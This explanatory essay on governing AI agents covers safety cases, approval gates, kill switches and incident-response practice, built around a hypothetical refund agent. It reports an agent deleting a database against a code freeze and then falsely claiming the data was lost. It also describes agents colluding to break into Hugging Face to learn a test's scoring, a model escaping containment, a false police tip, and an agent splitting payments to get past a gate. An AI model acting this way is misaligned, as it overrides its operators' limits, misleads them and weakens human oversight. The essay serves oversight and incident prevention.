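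Doctronic applies the same principle to medicines. Physicians count the first 250 requests separately for each group of medicines, so good results with blood pressure tablets do not allow the system to renew asthma inhalers on its own. For the retailer, a good record on photographed broken lamps is little evidence of how well the system will handle parcels that never arrived.

However, splitting actions by type leaves fewer cases of each. If the retailer divides 500 clean claims equally among five types, the bound for each is 3% instead of 0.6%. It makes sense to separate types that fail for different reasons and to combine those that differ only in name, such as claims for lamps and kettles that arrive broken.

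Only the cases that people review count towards the bound. With 250 clean cases reviewed beforehand and all of the next 1,000 reviewed afterwards, the bound for a group of medicines would be 0.24%. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, which would mean 350 reviewed cases in all and a bound of about 0.86%.

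### Safety cases and permits for driverless cars

A track record can seldom rule out rare disasters. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles that people drive. A carmaker would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars are no deadlier than human-driven ones. It would have changed the software many times before then.

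Another kind of evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Feng and colleagues' "autonomy case" is similar, but it covers how independently an agent acts, not how much harm it could do. In its safety case, the retailer might claim that the agent cannot lose more than 1,000 dollars in an hour without a supervisor's involvement. It would support this by showing that every payment goes through one system, that the system enforces the cap for all copies of the agent together, that the agent cannot change the cap, and that testers tried to exceed it and failed.

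This argument does not depend on how well the agent judges claims, so it still holds if the model changes. But it fails if any premise is false, for instance if a forgotten key lets the agent reach the bank directly. The people who write a safety case usually want approval, so someone who gains nothing from approval should check for false or missing premises.

Nolla's list of approved treatments could support part of a safety case because it limits the harm of a wrong prescription by preventing the system from prescribing a dangerous tablet. It does not limit the harm of a missed diagnosis, since a patient who treats a skin cancer as a spot may delay cancer treatment by months. The company therefore also needs evidence that the system refers suspicious cases to a physician. The best test would include many photographs of such cases, since they may be very rare among the system's first 500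 patients.

Outside regulators consider both kinds of evidence when deciding whether to permit driverless cars. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing with nobody at the wheel and for public use. A permit for public use covers specified roads and conditions, so approval for quiet streets does not extend to motorways. Companies can collect evidence from events much more common than deaths, such as minor collisions and moments when the safety driver takes over. The retailer can similarly count blocked payments and refunds that clerks corrected, though these predict large losses only if the large losses have similar causes.

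Cheng and colleagues take driverless cars as a model for agents, but the comparison is imperfect because a carmaker cannot issue its own permit, while the retailer decides for itself when to give its agent more freedom. The finance director's signature only partly makes up for the lack of an outside decision.

### The cost of widening too slowly

Limiting what an agent may do sometimes harms people other than those who set the limits. Nonalgorithmic, though critical of Doctronic, accepts that a quick prescription renewal matters to someone who has no car, cannot take time off work or lives far from a doctor. How much delay harms patients depends on the stage. While a physician approves each of Nolla's prescriptions, patients still get treatment, but later and at greater expense. The harm becomes serious if there are too few physicians to keep up.

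The retailer can calculate how long to wait. Review is worthwhile while the loss it might prevent per refund exceeds its cost, c. After n clean cases, the highest plausible error rate is 3/(n × d), where d is the share of errors that clerks catch. Clerks would prevent that same share of a loss L, so the most that review could save per refund is

3/(n × d) × d × L = 3L/n.

Review stops being worth its cost when the number of clean cases, n, reaches 3L/c, where L is the refund amount and c is the cost of one review. At 1.50 dollars per review, that means 80 clean cases for refunds of 40 dollars, 500 for refunds of 250 dollars and 2,000 for refunds of 1,000 dollars. The clerks' catch rate doesn't change these thresholds, because clerks who miss more errors provide weaker evidence but also prevent fewer losses.

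Suppose the retailer makes 60 refunds a month of between 200 and 300 dollars, averaging 250. Collecting 500 cases would take more than eight months, and the retailer will have only 180 when the three-month scope expires. At the trial's error rate of 0.5%, approving these refunds costs 90 dollars a month and saves 45, so waiting costs the retailer only a net 45 dollars a month.

Approving the 4,850 or so smaller refunds as well would cost 7,275 dollars a month and save about 420.

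Requiring 500 clean cases is demanding, since an agent with an error rate of 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of completing that many without the retailer's clerks noticing an error. If they notice one error, the retailer would need about 790 cases instead of 500. Where only a modest sum is at stake, it could accept 80% confidence instead of 95%, which reduces the requirement to about 270 clean cases. It should not accept the lower confidence for messages that might reveal a customer's address.

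At an error rate of 0.5%, raising the gate to 300 dollars would increase the retailer's expected loss from 820 to 865 dollars a month, still within the limit of 1,000. But with only 180 cases as evidence, the finance director's best course is to renew the scope at 200 dollars, let the agent pay a random tenth of the refunds just above the gate without approval, and review the record again in three months.

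## When and how is an agent's freedom reduced or suspended?

An organisation should restrict an agent as soon as the expected savings from preventing harm exceed the cost of the restriction. This usually takes much less evidence than giving the agent more freedom. Suppose that two weeks after the renewal, the online retailer's refunds manager notices that small claims from new customers have doubled. The cause could be fraud or a faulty batch of lamps. Having clerks approve every small refund would cost about 240 dollars a day. Fraudsters could take up to about 3,400 dollars a day, because genuine refunds use about 4,600 of the 8,000 dollars allowed under the daily cap. If clerks caught 60% of false claims, they would save about 2,040 dollars of that. Restoring approval is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a fraud is above 240 / 2,040, or about 12%. The retailer wanted much stronger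 evidence, 500 clean cases, to raise the approval gate to 300 dollars.

### Five responses, from mild to severe

NIST's framework asks for a way to disengage or deactivate a system (Manage 2.4), but the retailer has milder options too.

| Response | What might trigger it | Who can order it | How fast it must work | What carries on the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower a cap | Losses creep up, or clerks find more errors in one kind of claim | The refunds manager | Within a day | The agent, with clerks taking claims above the new cap |
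| Restore an approval gate | A new model, or confirmed losses of 1,000 dollars in a month | The refunds manager or deputy | Before the next payment leaves | The agent drafts, and clerks approve |
| Remove a tool | The agent uses the tool for something outside its purpose | The refunds manager or the security team | Within minutes | Clerks do that step by hand |
| Suspend the agent | A leak of personal data, attempts to get round a limit, or behaviour nobody can explain | Any supervisor on shift, or an automatic alarm | Within seconds | Clerks handle whole claims |
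| Retire the agent | Errors and supervision cost more than the agent saves, or simpler software can do the job | The finance director | Over weeks | The replacement, which runs alongside the agent at first |

A mild response is enough only when the retailer knows what has gone wrong. Lowering the cap on refunds, for example, does not stop an agent from sending addresses to strangers. If nobody can explain the agent's behaviour, the retailer cannot tell which tools are safe to leave connected, so it should suspend the agent before looking for the cause.

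Some responses take effect more slowly than they appear to. The refund agent's tokens last 30 minutes, so if the authorisation server only stops issuing new ones, the agent can keep paying refunds for up to half an hour. The payment system also has to reject existing tokens and freeze any refunds still in their two-hour hold. Suppose that wrong refunds run at 500 dollars an hour, below the hourly cap, and a supervisor suspends the agent after five hours. By then 1,500 dollars has been paid out, but the retailer can still save the last 1,000 if the suspension covers the held refunds.

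More people should have the power to stop the agent than to restart it. If a night supervisor suspends the agent by mistake, the retailer delays about seven refunds an hour until someone corrects the mistake. A supervisor who has to wake a director before suspending the agent may wait until morning.

Bad luck alone can trigger the return to approval. Small refunds lose the retailer about 700 dollars in a normal month. One wrong 400-dollar refund that a clerk misses takes the total past the 1,000-dollar trigger, and at the trial's error rate this would happen in about a quarter of months. Restoring approval for a full month would cost about 7,275 dollars. The retailer could instead restore it for a week, at about 1,700 dollars, while someone reviews the month's wrong refunds, and extend it only if the errors have a common cause.

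An organisation may retire an agent even if it hasn't failed. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, wrote guidance on agents with its counterparts in four other countries. They advise organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value, since these may carry less risk than an agent. The retailer might find that a fixed rule, such as refunding any broken item under ten dollars, settles many claims without a language model. When it retires the agent, it should cancel every credential the agent held and keep the logs for as long as customers can dispute a decision.

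### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin reported on X that the agent had deleted the production database, although he had declared a code freeze and instructed it to change nothing. The database held live data on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrote that nobody could recover the data, but Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked.

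Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases so that an agent working on a draft would not touch live data. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but cannot change the code. Masad pointed users to an existing one-click restore for a whole project.

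These changes removed access that the agent had not needed and did not otherwise restrict it. The planning mode would also enforce a code freeze, which had been only an instruction. Masad wrote that the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". That is plausible if the agent has no credentials for the live database, but it could still write a faulty update that damages live data once the user publishes it.

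The false message about recovery might have led Lemkin to give up on data that a backup still held. Any organisation that plans to reverse an agent's mistakes faces the same risk, so its staff need to know how to restore a system without asking the agent that damaged it.

### OpenAI from July to November 2026

Replit had to close one gap in access. OpenAI revised its rules repeatedly over four months, partly because its first changes did not prevent a second failure.

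In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Limits on individual agents do little when hundreds cooperate, which is why the retailer's caps apply to all copies of its agent combined.

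OpenAI announced its first restrictions on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The company promised more secure research environments and closer monitoring of models' written reasoning. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

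On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access from an environment meant to have none. OpenAI's monitoring detected the access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). A kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

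The revised rules, which the company set out on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, cover three matters:

- Internet access: training of the most advanced models runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment.
- Halting: a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.
- Wider use: a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

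As 凤凰网 explains, the new halt depends less on individual teams because the infrastructure that runs the models enforces it, so no research project has to build its own off switch. If the central system fails, a safeguard stops the output of frontier research jobs. Jobs also pause automatically when monitoring finds that a model has reached the real internet.

Even so, a large group of agents can do a lot in 35 seconds. If 1,200 agents each took one action a second, they would take 42,000 actions before they stopped. The 35 seconds are also counted from the order to stop, not from the first forbidden action, so slow detection can matter far more than a slow shutdown. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed similar escapes that summer. Many researchers at the leading companies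 thought that hundreds or even thousands more might have occurred.

*OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, and it concedes that even several layers of isolation may fail. The rules are a few weeks old, so it is too early to judge them by their results.

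OpenAI decides for itself when training may resume. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offered only initial guidelines while it worked on a framework. Someone who gains nothing from a restart should check these documents, as with any safety case.

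### The federal practices for control incidents

On 16 October, NIST published key practices for handling incidents, which it wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The ten practices are mainly for developers such as OpenAI, whose agents work on long tasks with little supervision, but the three agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. A shop's refund agent is a borderline case, but the definitions are still useful to the shop.

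A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task, or the operator's means of human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so following a prompt injection does not count. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

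| What the refund agent does | How the definitions apply |
|---|---|
| Pays 150 dollars because a customer's letter contains a hidden instruction | Not a control incident, because an attacker instructed it |
| Unprompted, splits a 380-dollar refund into four payments and gets past the approval gate | A control incident, if the retailer considers it significant |
| Tries the same, but the payment system sends the third payment to a clerk | Probably a near-miss |
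| Misreads a photograph and refunds an unbroken lamp | An ordinary error within its limits |

The retailer needs to respond to all four events, but in different ways. It might block attachments after the first and do no retraining after the last, since it tolerates a few such errors. The near-miss does no harm, but it shows that the agent will look for a way round the gate, which is a reason to test the other limits.

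Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, lists the ten practices under five stages:

- Prepare: build technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and test and secure the monitors themselves.
- Respond: collect, keep and analyse evidence, and shut down unwanted activity.
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
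- Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

Much of the work happens before any incident. Under "Prepare", NIST, NSA and CISA recommend writing a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, using software to enforce those responses automatically, and running drills for staff. They also want organisations to score the severity of incidents, but list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now an organisation that follows the practices has to devise its own scale.

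The "Recover" practice calls for organisations to strengthen containment by closing the gap that the agent used, and to verify it by checking that the limits hold, including those that did not fail this time. An organisation in a hurry may do only one. If the refund agent got past the gate by splitting a payment, the retailer would add a limit on the order's total. Before restarting the agent, testers should try two payments on one order, two orders from one customer, and two copies of the agent at once. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the guidance also calls for a root-cause analysis. Without one, the retailer would not know whether the new model, a changed instruction or the clerks' slow queue had led the agent to split payments. A cautious retailer would then restart the agent under full approval and keep it there until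 it has built up a clean record.

Johnson reports that, under the guidance, executives should be more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them about the risks. This suits a restart, where a day's delay does little harm. It would be dangerous for a pause if staff thought they had to wait for an executive before stopping the agent. An organisation can let a supervisor or an automatic alarm stop the agent at once and leave executives to decide whether to keep it paused.

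### Who is responsible for what?

The federal practices address the organisation that runs the agent, but several organisations may contribute to the same failure. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and its report on the workshop is IR 8621. NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. The report includes participants' views on roles, but there is no agreed division of duties that a retailer could copy into a contract.

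Suppose the supplier installs a new model and the refund agent starts promising customers more than the returns policy allows. The model developer can correct the model, and the supplier may be able to restore the old version. The retailer can do neither, but it can cut off the agent's payments and messages within seconds. It should do so without waiting to find out who is at fault. Its contract should specify who warns whom and how soon, who keeps which logs, and how long the old model stays available.

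IR 8621 covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. An update could help with cases in which an agent does harm using permissions it legitimately holds.

### People outside the organisation

An agent may harm outsiders who have no contract with the organisation and do not know that it uses an agent. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the federal practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

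Under the practices, organisations should coordinate with affected parties and open a channel for third parties to report incidents. But the practices are voluntary, so they give victims no right to a warning, and an organisation cannot warn anyone about an incident it has not noticed. Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months, most of which passed before Anthropic detected the tip. Better detection could have shortened the delay by weeks, compared with days for a faster notification rule.

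Evoke Security reports that the leading closed AI models would not help Hugging Face investigate the break-in because their safeguards flagged the evidence as possibly malicious. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model with openly available weights instead. Evoke Security advises firms to have a substitute model ready. SANS, which trains security staff, suggests that firms check whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to ask for and what they owe their own customers.

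Parnes's criticism is therefore fair as far as rights go, though a voluntary document could not have created any. The retailer can do more for its customers than the practices require. When it finds that the agent wrongly refused one claim, it can search the logs for similar refusals and pay those customers too, including those who never complained.

### Why organisations act too late

An organisation with a working off switch may still hesitate to use it, and switching the agent off becomes more disruptive the longer it has worked well. The retailer's clerks now spend about 70 hours a month reviewing large refunds and refusals. Without the agent, they would have to handle all 6,250 monthly claims from start to finish, which would take about 1,040 hours at ten minutes each. That is the work of six or seven full-time clerks, whom the retailer may no longer employ. Saul (2026), who heads the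 incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

An organisation that suspends an agent can pay for more staff hours sooner than it can restore lost skills. Clerks who have only approved the agent's drafts for a year may have forgotten how to question a courier or spot a false receipt, as Bainbridge's work on automation would predict. New clerks would have nobody to learn from. In the first weeks of a suspension, clerks might then make more errors than the agent did, and managers could take those errors as proof that suspending it was a mistake.

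Commercial pressure adds to the reluctance to pause, because the harm a pause does to a business is easier to see than the losses it prevents. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its own pause hurt its competitive position. The company argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, and proposes that all developers show adequate safeguards at agreed thresholds before they continue. It does not specify the exact threshold. Shared rules would make caution less of a disadvantage, but they would also slow OpenAI's rivals, so OpenAI has its own interest in supporting them.

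Fear of liability can make a company slow to admit that anything is wrong. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, which states what failed and when the company found out, is as useful to a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A manager who suspends an agent creates a record that they knew about a problem. That may look bad in court, though knowing about the problem and letting the agent continue would look worse.

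### Rules made in advance

An organisation can make some decisions about restricting or suspending an agent before it has a reason to avoid them. CyberScoop reports that joint guidance from Australia and its partners makes system designers, not the agent, responsible for deciding which actions need a person's approval. This division should also work for suspension, with people choosing the triggers while the agent is working well and ordinary software applying them. A manager whose budget depends on the agent then does not have to order the pause.

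The retailer could adopt these rules:

- When a trigger is met, the restriction takes effect automatically and stays until the finance director signs a decision that states the cause and the repair.
- Nobody may relax a trigger in the month in which the agent meets it. This would stop the retailer from raising its tolerance from 1,000 dollars to 1,500 after losing 1,400.
- Clerks handle a random 5% of claims without the agent. At ten minutes each, these 310 or so claims take about 52 hours a month and cost about 1,560 dollars, but they keep the clerks in practice and give the retailer a human baseline.
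- Twice a year, a supervisor suspends the agent without warning on a quiet day, and the staff measure how long it takes to stop and how fast the queue grows.

The 5% rule is expensive for a retailer that tolerates losses of 1,000 dollars a month. A small shop might prefer slower service during a suspension, since refunding a lamp three days late does little harm. A hospital or a bank could not make that choice so easily, which is why the OCC (2026) has examiners consider whether a bank can keep critical processes going while it contains a failure.

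A fixed trigger can fail if nobody collects the data it depends on. The retailer's rule counts confirmed losses, so if the retailer stops looking for wrong refunds, the total will never reach 1,000 dollars and the agent will keep its freedom. The retailer can add another trigger so that the payment system restores full approval if clerks check fewer than 300 randomly chosen refunds in a month, and keeps it in place until they catch up.
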